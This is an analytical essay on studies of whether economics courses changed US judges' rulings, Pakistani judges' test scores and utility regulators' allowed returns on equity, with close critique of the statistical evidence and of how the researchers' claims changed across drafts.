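The manuscript describes the result as a "15 percent" increase in one place and as 16–17 percentage points in another. Percentage points is the correct unit, because each vote counts as 0 or 1 in the regressions. The four estimates in the regression table run from 0.157 to 0.172, which means increases of 15.7 to 17.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the main estimate is wide, from about 3 points to about 29.

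Converting the 16-point rise into a percentage increase requires knowing how often judges voted against these agencies to begin with. The manuscript's summary statistics put the average at 87%, which is puzzling because federal appeals courts generally uphold agencies more often than not. The figure may be the share of votes in the agencies' favour, in which case the share against them would have more than doubled, from about 13% to 29%. If the label is correct, a judge who started at the average could not have moved by 16 points, since that would take the total past 100%. The regressions could also contain the same reversal, in which case the effect would have the opposite sign. The separately coded conservative votes also rose after the course, which counts against that reading but doesn't explain the 87% average.

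The size of the effect is another reason for caution. In Posner's figures, the gap between the votes of Republican and Democratic appointees is under 5 percentage points across all kinds of cases. The gap is probably wider in labour and environmental disputes, but it would still be remarkable for a two-week course to move votes by three times the overall gap.

The weights are the most serious weakness here. Without them, the estimate falls from nearly 16 points to slightly below zero, and its confidence interval, from about −6 to +4, excludes an effect of the reported size. Capping the heaviest 1% of the weights reduces the estimate to 11.5 points, which is significant only at the 10% level. The effect must therefore come mainly from judges who heard few agency cases in a given year. Ash and colleagues say this is partly because the course had more effect in the early years, when caseloads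 were lighter. That fits the language results, but their table gives it little support for votes, since the estimate is 16.5 points for the years before 1987 and 15.7 for the whole period. A better argument for them is that the effect was nearly twice as large in courts where few colleagues had yet attended. Even so, the data show no overall increase in the number of cases the agencies lost because of the course.

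Three of the four versions of the analysis also show a pre-trend, with attenders already turning against the agencies in the three years before they took the course. Judges may have applied because their views were already shifting. The queue for places gives some protection against this, but less if the shift took several years, because a judge's views would still have been shifting after an extra year's wait.

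The pre-trend disappears and the effect remains when Ash and colleagues allow each judge a separate trend over time, or adjust for how the judge voted before the course. They also formally tested how sharply the earlier trend would have had to bend, at about the time of the course, to produce the result by itself. The effect passes this test only if one assumes that trends bend fairly little. In a shorter comparison limited to judges with votes in every year, the estimates stay positive but become too noisy to show much. Ash and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that the judges were already changing and the course reinforced the change.

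The best evidence for an effect is that the estimate is still about 10 points and clearly significant when the comparison group includes judges who never attended. However, the effect again disappears without the weights. Some judges probably became harder on these agencies around the time they took the course. It is much less certain how much of that change the course caused, and whether it affected enough votes to matter to the agencies.

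### Prison sentences

The sentencing result is firmer, even though criminal law was a small part of the syllabus. After the course, district judges sent convicted offenders to prison about 6 percentage points more often than other attendees, an increase of about one-seventh relative to the 44% average in the data. Ash and colleagues report 24 versions of the estimate, with different controls, weights and comparison groups. All are positive, and 22 are significant at the 5% level. Sentences also became about 20% longer in the main estimate, but that figure is significant only at the 10% level and falls to about 8% over whole careers.

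The link between the rise in prison sentences and what the course taught is weaker than it first appears. The prison rate rose by 8 percentage points for crimes other than drug offences and by less than 5 for drug crimes, where the estimate is not significant. Ash and colleagues connect the difference with Friedman's lectures, since judges who came to see drug use as a victimless crime would have had less reason to punish it. But a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the groups differ. The gap here is about 3 points, and its margin of error is several times larger. Over the judges' whole careers the gap nearly closes, with a rise of 5.7 points for other crimes and 5.1 for drugs. Mandatory minimum terms could also explain any gap that does exist, because Congress had set them for many federal drug offences, leaving judges less choice whatever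 they thought of Friedman.

The sentencing analysis also cannot rely on a waiting list to determine when judges attended. The data begin in 1992, so only judges who attended in the 1990s appear in them both before and after the course. By then the course no longer had more applicants than places, and judges could more or less choose when to go. Sentencing did not visibly drift before judges attended, which is reassuring. However, the result fails the formal test for nonlinear trends, and the year-by-year estimates are clearly above zero only for the first two years after the course.

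If the effect on sentencing is real, it is surprising, because the course said little about criminal law. Judges might have picked up the idea that penalties must outweigh the gains from crime and applied it to sentencing without further teaching. Alternatively, contact with conservative colleagues and lecturers might have made some judges tougher in general, but this does not fit well with the evidence from the appeals courts, where the votes of judges who attended hardly changed outside labour and regulation.

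### Antitrust and the conservative turn

Antitrust, the law on monopolies and mergers, was a priority for Manne and a field in which the economics of the 1970s gave clear advice. Economists of the Chicago school argued that the threat of new entrants keeps even dominant firms in check, so courts should intervene less. If the course changed rulings in any field, it would probably be this one, but there are too few cases to tell. Ash and colleagues had only about 100 cases from the years around a judge's attendance. For those years, the estimated change in votes against antitrust claims is 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 30 points either way. Over whole careers the estimate is 12 points, which is also not statistically significant, though it is in a few versions with other controls. The coding adds noise too, because it counts a ruling as favourable to the claimant if the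 claimant won anything at all, even a purely procedural point.

For a broader picture, Ash and colleagues used a database in which legal researchers had read a 5% sample of appeals up to 2002 and marked each vote as liberal or conservative. Rejecting a criminal defendant's procedural claim, for instance, counts as conservative. After the course, the share of conservative votes in labour and regulatory cases rose by 30 percentage points in the short run. That estimate comes from only 800 votes, and one version of it exceeds 100 points, which is impossible. Ash and colleagues attribute this to using too many controls for so small a sample. They found no significant change in other kinds of cases. One of Farrell's readers objected that a conservative vote may simply be a correct one, and compared the course to a conference where doctors learn of a better drug and start to prescribe it. The database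 can't be used to test this objection, because its labels don't record whether a vote was correct.

Ash and colleagues use these votes to work out how persuasive the course was. They avoid the 30-point figure and take the smallest estimate, 0.05, which covers whole careers. Before the course, 46% of the attenders' votes in economics cases were already conservative, so it could only change the remaining 54%. The persuasion rate is the share of those that it did change:

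0.05 / (1 − 0.46) = 0.05 / 0.54 ≈ 0.09, or 9%.

The course looks about as persuasive as a partisan television channel. Other researchers have estimated persuasion rates of 11.6% for Fox News on Republican voting and 19.5% for a ten-week Washington Post subscription on Democratic voting.

They then estimate how much of the judiciary's turn to the right the course might explain. Between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, the chance that a vote was conservative rose by 0.2. If 40% of circuit judges attended and each became 0.05 more likely to vote conservatively, the course would have raised the average chance by 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, a tenth of the total rise.

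The arithmetic is right, but its starting estimate is too uncertain for the results to mean much. The estimate of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.07, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.09 to a rise of about 0.19. The persuasion rate could then be between −16% and 35%, and the course's share of the conservative turn between −17% and 38%. The calculation also assumes the effect stays constant for the rest of a judge's career, although the design is suited to short-run effects. The 0.05 applies only to labour and regulatory cases, which make up about 30% of the total. If the rise of 0.2 refers to cases of all kinds, and the course changed nothing outside those cases, the course would account for nearer 3% of that rise.

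### What changed between the drafts and the journal

Ash and colleagues circulated the work for almost nine years before publishing it, and the early versions made stronger claims. In the June 2017 abstract, they wrote that the course was "more predictive" of decisions than political party. They also reported that judges used more economics language after sitting with colleagues who had attended, and that attenders gave sentences 20% (about ten months) longer after the sentencing guidelines became advisory in 2005. The published abstract contains none of these claims.

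The 2018 draft reached the largest audience. The Intercept's *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative* repeated its claim that the program accounted for 28–42% of the rise in judicial conservatism, a figure that is now 10%. Farrell quoted passages from the same draft reporting that, among judges who had attended, sentences differed more between black and white defendants and between men and women. Ash and colleagues connected this with lectures that defended unequal punishment as efficient. The 2024 manuscript still mentions such a lecture but no longer reports the gaps.

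Some estimates of the course's effect shrank, but two are now about three times as large as in 2018. According to The Intercept, the 2018 estimates were about 5 points for votes against labour and environmental agencies and 2 points for the chance of prison. The agency estimate can change a great deal with the comparison group. In the 2022 draft, Ash and colleagues put it at just under 10 points when they included judges who never attended, and at about 16 when they left them out.

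In the 2022 draft, Ash and colleagues still reported that judges who had attended the course gave longer sentences after the sentencing guidelines loosened in 2005. Attenders and non-attenders had sentenced alike before the change, but attenders' sentences were about ten months longer afterwards. The claim rested mainly on comparing these two groups, a comparison that Ash and colleagues reject elsewhere. Removing it made the paper more consistent but left it with no evidence about what such judges do when they have more discretion. The antitrust finding also weakened. The 2022 abstract said that attenders favoured laxer enforcement, but by 2024 the results had become "mostly noisy and null".

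The reversal on peer influence has the widest implications. Naidu told The Intercept that the effect was "like a virus", and the article described economics training as something that would eventually spread through the whole judiciary. In the 2024 manuscript, Ash and coauthors tested whether judges changed as more of their colleagues attended the course, and found little sign of it in the judges' language or their votes in agency cases. A separate test within three-judge panels also found no effect. They describe one case that may show peer influence. In 1981 Irving Kaufman, who had not taken the course, wrote an opinion on predatory pricing that drew heavily on the theory of marginal cost, and Charles Brieant, who had attended in 1979, was on the same panel. But Kaufman's opinion credits an influential 1975 article by the Harvard professors Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner, which he could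 have learned of from the lawyers in the case.

The margins of error in these tests are wide, so some influence between colleagues remains possible. Ash and colleagues rely on that possibility in two places. They leave out the judges who never attended partly because those judges may have picked up economics from colleagues who did, and their agency analysis shows no pre-trend only in the version that adjusts for how many colleagues had attended. If the spread was negligible, it is more likely that the adjustment removes the pre-trend just by adding noise.

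## Whether trained judges decide better or only differently

If the Manne program did turn judges against labour and environmental agencies, their decisions could have become better or worse, depending on whether most of the extra rules they struck down were unlawful or badly supported. Counting votes can't show which happened, so researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on who won.

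### What could count as better

A ruling can be right in law if it applies the statute as higher courts read it. It can also be right about the facts, such as whether a merger would raise prices, have good consequences, or be well reasoned, stating its grounds openly and answering each side's arguments. A ruling can have some of these qualities and lack others. For example, a judge who faithfully applies a bad precedent is right in law but may still do harm. Factual accuracy is the easiest of the four to define, but courts seldom learn whether they achieved it. When a judge blocks a merger, nobody sees the prices the merged firm would have charged.

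Researchers use substitutes, and the commonest is the appeal. A losing party with good advice should appeal when

(chance of winning the appeal) × (amount at stake) > (cost of appealing).

Suppose an appeal costs $500,000. A company with $10 million at stake should appeal if its chance of winning is above 5%, but with $1 million at stake, the chance must be above 50%. A judge who hears bigger cases will therefore face more appeals even without making more mistakes. The chance of winning also depends on the higher court, so a plaintiff who expects a hostile panel may not appeal a real error.

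A reversal is a stronger sign of error, because another court has examined the ruling and rejected it. But only appealed cases can be reversed, and reversal measures agreement with the higher court. The Supreme Court upholds only about 30% of the circuit decisions it reviews, according to Ash and colleagues, so a reversal there is poor evidence that the circuit judge was careless. Citations measure how useful later judges find an opinion, though judges also cite opinions to disagree with them. Tests have fixed answers, but the examiner chooses those answers, and a judge who does well on a test may not rule differently in court.

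### Appeals in antitrust cases

Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, used appeals to study judges who had taken courses at the Law and Economics Center, which ran the Manne program. The method suits antitrust fairly well because the legal questions have become largely economic. A merger is unlawful, for instance, if it may substantially lessen competition, which courts now treat as a question about harm to consumers. The parties usually hire economists, so they should be able to tell when a judge gets the economics wrong. Such errors also seemed likely to be common, since only 24% of the 42 antitrust economists in an American Bar Association survey thought judges usually understood the economic issues in a case.

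Baye and Wright collected 714 published decisions on the merits of antitrust claims from 1996 to 2006. Federal district judges wrote 641 of them, and administrative law judges at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote the other 73. The administrative law judges decide the agency's own cases first, and appeals go to the commissioners. To measure economic complexity, Baye and Wright searched each decision for 14 terms, including "econometrics", "regression", "game theory", "economist" and "expert report". They called a decision complex if it contained any of the terms, which gave 222 complex decisions and 492 simple ones. They counted a judge as trained only if the judge had attended a course before issuing the decision.

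In the raw figures, losing parties appealed 22.7% of trained judges' decisions and 35.5% of untrained judges' decisions. Much of the difference reflects the kind of court, because none of the FTC's administrative law judges had taken the training and parties appealed almost all of their decisions. The table uses Baye and Wright's totals to separate the two kinds of judge.

| Who made the decision | Decisions | Share appealed |
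|---|---|---|
| District judges with the training | 97 | 22.7% |
| District judges without it | 544 | 27.9% |
| FTC administrative law judges, all without it | 73 | 91.8% |

Among district judges the raw gap is about 5 points, with a margin of error of about 9. Chance alone could easily produce it.

Baye and Wright's main regressions separate simple cases from complex ones and control for the year, the type of case, the type of plaintiff and the court. In simple cases, parties appealed trained judges' decisions about 10 percentage points less often, a large difference given the overall appeal rate of 26% for simple cases. The estimate is significant at the 5% level only without the controls. With them, it is mostly significant at the 10% level, but in one version it is not. The estimate is 9.5 points when the sample includes only district judges.

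The benefit did not appear in complex cases. With controls, parties appealed trained judges' complex decisions 6 to 9 percentage points more often than those of untrained judges, with a margin of error of about 24 points. Baye and Wright conclude that basic economics training helps judges with easy antitrust cases but doesn't prepare them for cases where econometricians disagree. That is plausible, but their data can't establish it, because the estimates for simple and complex cases differ by about 20 points, with a margin of error of roughly 27. If trained judges heard complex cases as often as other district judges did, only about 25 of their 97 decisions were complex. They decided two merger cases and none in which the FTC was the plaintiff, so the study offers almost no evidence on the disputes where the economics is hardest.

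The coding of complexity is also open to question, because it relies on words the judge chose to write. Ash and colleagues found that circuit judges used more economics language after the Manne program. If trained district judges are also more likely to mention "economic analysis" in cases of middling difficulty, those cases would be coded as complex, and their remaining simple cases would be easier than other judges' simple cases. Those simple cases would draw fewer appeals even if trained judges decided them no better. But the same shift should have lowered the appeal rate for trained judges' complex cases, and that rate did not fall, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

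Reversal rates, like appeal rates, favor the trained judges, but they add little evidence because few of those judges' decisions were appealed. Higher courts reversed 3 of the 22 appealed decisions by trained judges (13.6%) and 23.7% of those by other judges. Two more reversals would have raised the trained judges' rate to 22.7%, nearly the same as the others'.

### Whether the training explains the lower appeal rate

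Baye and Wright compare trained judges with other judges, but judges weren't randomly assigned to the courses, so the trained ones may have been abler or more curious to begin with. Baye and Wright tried to control for this with the judge's party, number of previous antitrust opinions, and whether the judge held a master's degree or doctorate. None of these changed the estimates much, but a master's degree is a crude measure of ability, and they accept that they can't rule the problem out. They also suggest that judges who sign up for basic economics probably know the least about it. But Ash and colleagues found that circuit judges who attended were already using more economics language in their opinions beforehand.

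Comparing the same judges before and after the course would have been better, and Baye and Wright had the dates to attempt it. By their figures, judges who attended at some point wrote 128 of the decisions (17.9%), 97 of them after attending. The 31 decisions from before are probably too few to show much.

The attendance records may also be incomplete. Most came from a database that an environmental group critical of the courses had built from judges' financial disclosures for 1992 to 2004. Baye and Wright added later disclosures and the Center's own records. About 40% of federal judges had attended the Manne program by 1990, but the judges Baye and Wright list as attenders wrote only 20% of the district court decisions. Retirements may explain the difference. If some early attenders were instead counted as untrained, the true effect could be larger than the estimate.

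The most important gap in Baye and Wright's analysis is that it has no variable for who won. If trained judges ruled for defendants more often, appeals could fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of the decisions. Private plaintiffs may have less money for an appeal than the companies they sue, and they have less reason to pay for one if the circuit court also leans towards defendants. By then, many circuit panels included a judge who had attended the Manne program, and those judges would probably agree more often with a district judge who had learned the same economics, whether or not it was sound. A fall in appeals after training could therefore reflect greater skill or a shared outlook.

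Joshua Wright worked at George Mason University, which housed the Center, and the paper thanks Henry Manne and Henry Butler for comments. These ties don't show that the numbers are wrong, and the paper lists their limitations frankly. But some of its conclusions go further than its evidence. Baye and Wright's abstract says that trained judges' decisions draw fewer appeals, without adding that this held only in simple cases. They also argue that advanced training or court-appointed experts would improve complex decisions more than specialised antitrust courts would, but they didn't test advanced training separately, and no judge in their sample used a court-appointed expert. Their argument against specialised courts rests on the finding that judges who had written more antitrust opinions did not face significantly fewer appeals, though most of the judges had written few or none.

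### Citations and careers of Manne program attenders

Ash and colleagues cite Baye and Wright as evidence that economics might help judges reach correct decisions, and they looked for signs of this in their own data. They measured how often judges in other circuits cited opinions by judges who had taken the course. Courts in other circuits are free to ignore these opinions, so their citations are a better sign of respect than citations from courts that must follow them. Citations did not rise after the course, in economics cases or in others, and may have fallen. The estimates are noisy, so a modest improvement is possible. Judges who took the course did not use more statistical language afterward either, though a judge can understand a regression without writing about it.

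Some raw totals in the Manne study show that attenders had influence, but the totals are not evidence about quality without matching figures for other judges, or for the same judges before the course. Attenders wrote the lead opinion in 28,720 circuit cases between 1976 and 2005, and later circuit cases cited those opinions more than 300,000 times. The Supreme Court upheld 129 of their lead opinions, and in 61 cases it reversed a circuit decision from which an attender had dissented.

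District judges who took the course were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely, depending on the controls, to be promoted to a circuit court than colleagues on the same court who did not. The gap was 9 points for promotions by Republican presidents and under 3 points, which was not significant, for promotions by Democrats. Ash and colleagues say that the effect comes entirely from Republican presidents, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two gaps differ.

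Promotion is a doubtful measure of a judge's quality, since presidents choose judges partly for their outlook. It is also weaker evidence about the course than the votes are, because in their promotion analysis Ash and colleagues compare judges who took the course with judges who never did, which they avoid in their main estimates. An ambitious judge may be more likely both to take a prestigious course and to win promotion.

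The same comparison shows a clearer party difference in membership of the Federalist Society, an organisation of conservative and libertarian lawyers. Ash and colleagues identified 170 federal judges as members. Among Republican appointees, attenders were nearly 9 percentage points more likely to belong than non-attenders. Among Democratic appointees, they were about 4 points less likely, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The course may have introduced Republican judges to people in the Society, or judges who already knew them may have been keener to attend. If the course had made judges of both parties more conservative, Democratic attenders should not have been less likely to belong.

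The course seems to have changed judges' ideology, if at all, more on markets and regulation than on conservative law in general. Judges who attended did not cite opinions by appointees of Ronald Reagan or George H. W. Bush any more often than before. Nor did they cite the Bill of Rights more, which Ash and colleagues treated as a possible sign of a turn towards conservative constitutional theory.

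### Four hours of economics in Pakistan

The field experiment at Pakistan's Sindh Judicial Academy, by contrast, did assign judges at random. For Kayani and Shah's *Strengthening Judicial Independence* (2026), the academy randomly selected 200 district and sessions judges. About 180 attended an online course on 15 and 16 December 2025. It lasted about four hours in total and covered ideas such as opportunity cost, efficiency and the time value of money (the principle that a sum today is worth more than the same sum later).

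All the judges first took a multiple-choice test of legal and economic reasoning, and 167 submitted answers. Kayani and Shah then randomly split these judges into two groups. One took a second test, of "judicial rationality", before the course, and the other took it afterward. The estimated effect of the teaching is the difference between the groups' scores on the second test, adjusted for their scores on the first.

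Kayani and Shah scored the tests with item response theory, a method common in large standardised exams. In its fullest form, the chance that a person of ability θ answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones, and c is the chance of guessing right. With five options, c is about 0.2, so a judge whose ability exactly matches the difficulty has a 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 60% chance. Kayani and Shah estimated three versions of the model, one of which leaves out guessing.

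Judges who took the second test after the course scored about 9 percentile points higher. The estimate is 9.4 in the version without guessing, significant at the 5% level, and 9.0 and 8.9 in the other two, significant only at the 10% level. The three versions analyse the same answers, so they amount to one borderline result. Kayani and Shah's abstract and their March 2026 policy brief report a positive effect, but the introduction to the full paper says the data did not establish a significant one.

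Drop-out could explain some of the gain. Of the 81 judges due to take the second test before the course, 18.5% did not submit it, compared with 30.2% of the 86 due to take it afterwards. If the less interested judges dropped out, those who remained would have scored better without any teaching. Adjusting for the first test helps but can't remove differences in motivation. The later group also took the same test online on a different day, when colleagues might already have told them about the questions.

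The bigger difficulty is that the second test didn't measure judicial rationality as Kayani and Shah define it. They define it by the quality of a judge's reasoning, such as whether it states its grounds openly and shows that the court considered both sides' arguments, and multiple-choice questions can't measure that. The 11 questions ask for the right outcome in a short case, and the answer key often justifies that outcome by economic efficiency. In one, a railway passenger drops a package of fireworks, and the explosion knocks over a fan that injures a bystander. The correct answer is that the railway owes her nothing, because nobody could have foreseen the injury. This follows a famous 1928 American case, but the key also gives the reason that making firms pay for unpredictable accidents would hurt productivity. A judge who thinks the railway should bear the loss, because it can afford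 to and the bystander can't, gets no marks.

Another question asks how a court should set the price of painkillers. The answer marked correct is a benchmark based on similar drugs, costs and a reasonable profit. A price ceiling with exceptions for firms whose costs rise is marked wrong, though many regulators would find it sensible. Judges who did well on the rest of the test were less likely to choose the benchmark, so Kayani and Shah dropped the question. The scoring method can detect a question that doesn't fit the others, but not a bias that all the questions share.

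At most, then, the gain is good evidence that judges can learn a few economic ideas in an afternoon or two and apply them when a question prompts them to. It is unknown whether they would rule differently in their own courts, and the test doesn't show how long the gain lasted. This matters because RASTA's *Strengthening Judicial Independence*, the project page of the Pakistani programme that funded the research, proposes using such tests to select and promote judges. If the answer key is weighted towards efficiency over fairness, a promotion exam would reward judges for sharing that preference as well as for their skill.

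Kayani and Shah also say that trained American judges gave sounder judgments in "complex antitrust cases". They cite Baye and Wright, who found no benefit from training in complex cases.

### How to tell skill from ideology

This evidence doesn't separate the effects of skill and ideology. Either could have produced the lower appeal rate that Baye and Wright found in simple cases, and either could have turned judges against the agencies.

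A better test would use cases in which the researchers know the right answer. They could simulate data on, say, a pollution rule, deciding in advance whether the rule saves lives. Judges would then read reports from two experts, one of whom has made a definite mistake. The agency would have the better evidence in half the cases and the company in the other half. The researchers would randomly assign judges to the course or to placebo training. The table uses made-up figures to show what they might find if half the rules are sound.

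| | Upholds sound rules | Upholds unsound rules | Correct decisions | Votes against the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the course | 70% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Course adds skill only | 80% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Course adds a leaning only | 50% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Course adds both | 70% | 30% | 70% | 50% |

A study that counted only votes against the agency would miss the gain in skill in the second row. In the third row it would find a large effect but could not show whether decisions had improved. The gap between the first two columns shows how well judges distinguish sound rules from unsound ones. It widens only when they gain skill, except near 0% or 100%, where a change of leaning alone can also alter it, so researchers would need a statistical model that separates accuracy from leaning. Repeating the exercise a few years later would show whether either change lasted.

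A test with simulated data can settle only factual disputes. If a rule saves lives at a high cost, the data can't show whether the cost is justified, and a course may influence that judgment most. Judges may also behave differently when their rulings don't affect a real company or defendant.

A cheaper check would be to go back to the real rulings, Baye and Wright's 714 decisions, and record which side won. If training made judges more accurate, losing plaintiffs and losing defendants should both have appealed less often, and higher courts should have reversed fewer rulings in each direction. If training mainly made judges friendlier to defendants, defendants should have won more often, and any fall in appeals should have come mostly from plaintiffs who thought the higher court would agree with the judge. The answer would be rough because trained judges made only 97 of the decisions, but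 researchers could add antitrust decisions made since 2006.

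## Finance lessons for utility regulators and statistics lessons for officials

When a state commission sets a utility's profit rate, researchers can compare it with a rate calculated from finance theory. They can therefore test whether a course moved rulings towards what it taught, which is hard to do with votes or appeals. Azgad-Tromer and Talley (2017), in *The Utility of Finance*, did this for a day of finance lessons that Eric Talley, a Columbia law professor, gave to American utility regulators. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, still cited it as a working paper.

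### How commissions set the profit rate

Private companies with local monopolies supply about three quarters of American electricity and gas customers. A state commission sets their prices to cover running costs and the cost of the money invested in power lines, pipes and plants. Roughly half of that money comes from lenders, and the interest on it is easy to look up. The rest comes from shareholders, who have no contract guaranteeing a particular return. The commission has to estimate the return they would need to keep investing, and that estimate becomes the allowed return on equity. In 1923 the Supreme Court held that this return should match the return on other businesses with "corresponding risks and uncertainties".

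The capital asset pricing model, the standard tool in corporate finance, puts a number on that comparison:

expected return = risk-free rate + beta × (expected market return − risk-free rate)

The risk-free rate is what government bonds pay. The expression in brackets is the equity risk premium, the extra return that investors expect for holding shares in general. Beta measures how strongly one company's shares move with the market, so a share with a beta of 0.5 tends to move 5% when the market moves 10%. Investors earn nothing extra for risks specific to one company, because they can avoid those risks by holding many different shares. Utilities usually have betas below 1. With made-up figures of 3% for government bonds, 6 percentage points for the premium and 0.6 for beta, the model gives 3 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.6%.

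Most state commissions prefer another method, which adds a share's dividend yield to the expected growth rate of its dividends. A share with a 4% yield and dividends expected to grow by 5% a year has an expected return of 9%. The difficulty is the growth forecast. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, whose method many states loosely follow, gives two-thirds of the weight to stock analysts' five-year forecasts and one-third to the expected growth of the whole economy. If the analysts expect 6% and the economy is expected to grow by 4.5%, the method assumes that the utility will grow by 5.5% a year for ever, which would eventually make it larger than the economy. Azgad-Tromer and Talley argue that such forecasts almost guarantee that the estimated return will be too high.

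They collected gas and electricity decisions from 2005 to 2016 across the United States and in several Canadian provinces. The average award was 10.1%, and the most common was exactly 10%, which remained common as interest rates fell. Average awards fell from nearly 11% in 2005 to about 9.5% in 2016, but bond yields fell faster, so the margin between awards and the yield on 20-year US government bonds widened from about 5.5 percentage points to about 7.5. The margin widened although the betas of utility shares had been falling since 2008.

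They then compared the margin that each commission awarded with the margin that the pricing model predicted for that utility:

awarded margin = constant + slope × predicted margin

If commissions followed the model, the constant would be 0 and the slope 1. Across 840 decisions, the constant was 7 points or more. Riskier utilities did not receive higher awards. The slope was between −0.14 and −0.24, and close to zero after an adjustment for the general level of awards each year.

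Azgad-Tromer and Talley read the constant as an excess return of 7.5 to 8.5%, comparable to the returns on a list of the decade's best investments. That overstates the excess, because the constant is the margin for a utility whose predicted margin is zero, and a typical utility deserves some margin for risk. In the example above, the model gives 3.6 points. If the commission awarded 6.5 points, about the middle of the range for those years, the excess would be about 3 points, which is still large and in line with later estimates.

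### Six hours of finance

From 2004 to 2016 an institute at the University of Colorado's law school ran a week-long workshop nearly every summer for state commissioners and their staff. For the first four years it taught the economics of regulation but no finance. In 2008 the organisers added a day of finance, with six hours of lectures on the dividend method and the pricing model, plus examples from real rate cases.

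The change in the syllabus gave Azgad-Tromer and Talley a natural experiment, with groups something like those a researcher would have created. By their attendance list, 35 commissions, including the District of Columbia's, sent someone at least once. Of these, 29 sent someone to a workshop with finance lessons, and six went only in the early years, before finance was taught. A commission that attended without hearing about finance received something close to placebo training, a similar week on related subjects with much the same lecturers. Azgad-Tromer and Talley count a commission as trained from the first year any of its members or staff attended the finance day.

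Trained commissions could then lower their awards across the board, or they could match awards more closely to each utility's risk. The table gives estimates of both effects in percentage points, controlling for lasting differences between states and for anything that affected every commission in the same year. An asterisk marks a result significant at the 5% level, and a plus sign marks one significant only at the 10% level.

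| Comparison group | Controls for the utility's finances | Decisions | Change in the level of awards | Change in the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All untrained commissions | No | 840 | −0.26 | +0.00 |
| All untrained commissions | Yes | 705 | −0.41+ | +0.04 |
| Only commissions that attended the workshop | No | 574 | −0.37 | +0.05 |
| Only commissions that attended the workshop | Yes | 478 | −0.55* | +0.08 |

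With the controls, awards fell by about half a percentage point, which on $1 billion of equity is $5 million less profit each year. Customers save more than that because their bills also cover the company's income tax. At the 35% federal rate of the time, a utility had to collect about $7.7 million to keep $5 million. In Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's data, the average electric utility in a rate case had about $2.4 billion of capital, 44% of it equity, so $1 billion is close to the typical equity stake.

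The half-point drop applies only to a utility with a predicted margin of zero, and Azgad-Tromer and Talley do not correct for this. The slope also increased, which offsets more of the drop at higher predicted margins. For the utility in the earlier example, with a predicted margin of 3.6 points, the last row of the table implies a change of −0.55 + 0.083 × 3.6 ≈ −0.25, or a drop of a quarter of a point. That figure is also unreliable because the slope estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that the typical saving was nearer $2.5 million than $5 million.

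The slope also better shows what the regulators learned. Commissions that had learned the pricing model should have started to award more to risky utilities and less to safe ones. Their slope after training was about 0.03, but under the model it should be 1. They seem to have learned that awards were too high without learning to rank utilities by risk. In a test with known right answers, that would show up more as a shift toward one kind of answer than as a gain in skill, although the shift may well have been correct.

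The change went against the industry's interest, because every utility wants a higher return, so the workshop is hard to describe as regulatory capture, whatever its other faults. In the Manne study, by contrast, trained judges seemed to turn against labour and environmental agencies. If lessons in economics just made officials friendlier to companies, trained commissions would have raised their awards. The direction more likely depends on the errors officials were making beforehand. A regulator who thinks in terms of market returns will notice an overgenerous award, just as a judge who thinks in terms of costs will notice an expensive rule.

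All of this depends on fragile estimates. Commissions chose whether and when to attend. Comparing attenders with one another deals with part of that problem, but a commission that sent people to the finance day may already have been uneasy about its awards, and Azgad-Tromer and Talley report no check for a trend in awards before the training. The result is statistically significant only with controls for each utility's size, debts and profits. Adding those controls also removes 96 to 135 decisions with missing data, so either the controls or the smaller sample could have strengthened the result. On the other hand, the study counts a commission as permanently trained even if its only attender left a year later, which would make the measured effect too small.

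Talley taught the finance day every year and then helped to evaluate it, as the paper discloses. With a single teacher, the data can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the teacher. Azgad-Tromer and Talley also doubt that awards closer to the theory are necessarily better policy. A generous return may pay for spare capacity that prevents blackouts, or keep taxpayers from having to save a utility from bankruptcy. A predictable return, even one that is too high, may reassure investors that the commission won't cut their profits once they have built the power lines. The pricing model also has flaws, including a tendency to predict returns that are too low for small companies.

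### How much of the gap a course could close

A later study, Rode and Fischbeck's *Regulated equity returns*, examined nearly four decades of American electricity cases. It found that utilities' returns exceeded the risk-free rate by a growing margin, which asset-pricing models did not seem to explain. One reason may be that commissions are reluctant to let returns fall below 10%, Rode and Fischbeck suggest.

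Dunkle Werner and Jarvis covered more than 3,500 electricity and gas cases from 1980 to 2022. They estimate that over the past three decades allowed returns exceeded the return shareholders required by 1 to 5 percentage points, costing customers around $7 billion a year (range $3 billion to $11 billion). Britain's regulator allowed returns up to 4 points lower, and utilities there still attracted investment. They also found that American commissions often round the return to a whole number, even though a fraction of a point is worth millions. They recommend more financial expertise for commissions and cite the Colorado workshop in support.

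Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's findings show why a short course would probably close only part of the gap. The pricing model's result depends heavily on its inputs, and each side in a rate case brings its own. With government bonds at 3%, a consumer group that assumes a beta of 0.5 and a premium of 5 points gets 5.5%, while a utility that assumes 0.9 and 7 points gets 9.3%. Both have applied the formula correctly. When Dunkle Werner and Jarvis used inputs at the high end of industry practice, the gap shrank to between half a point and 2 points. Regulators therefore need to know how to challenge an assumption about beta, which takes more than six hours of lectures to learn.

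Other causes of the gap have nothing to do with what regulators know. Utilities mostly decide when to ask for new prices, and they have little reason to ask when interest rates fall. So allowed returns rise quickly after bond yields increase and fall slowly after they decrease. The gap was about 0.14 points larger for each extra year that a set of prices stayed in force. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis suggest a fixed timetable for reviews, which would work even if commissioners understood little finance. Returns were also about 0.3 points lower when a case went through a full hearing than when the parties settled, a difference about the same size as the workshop's estimated effect. But hearings may not be the cause, because commissions may litigate the cases in which the utility has asked for too much.

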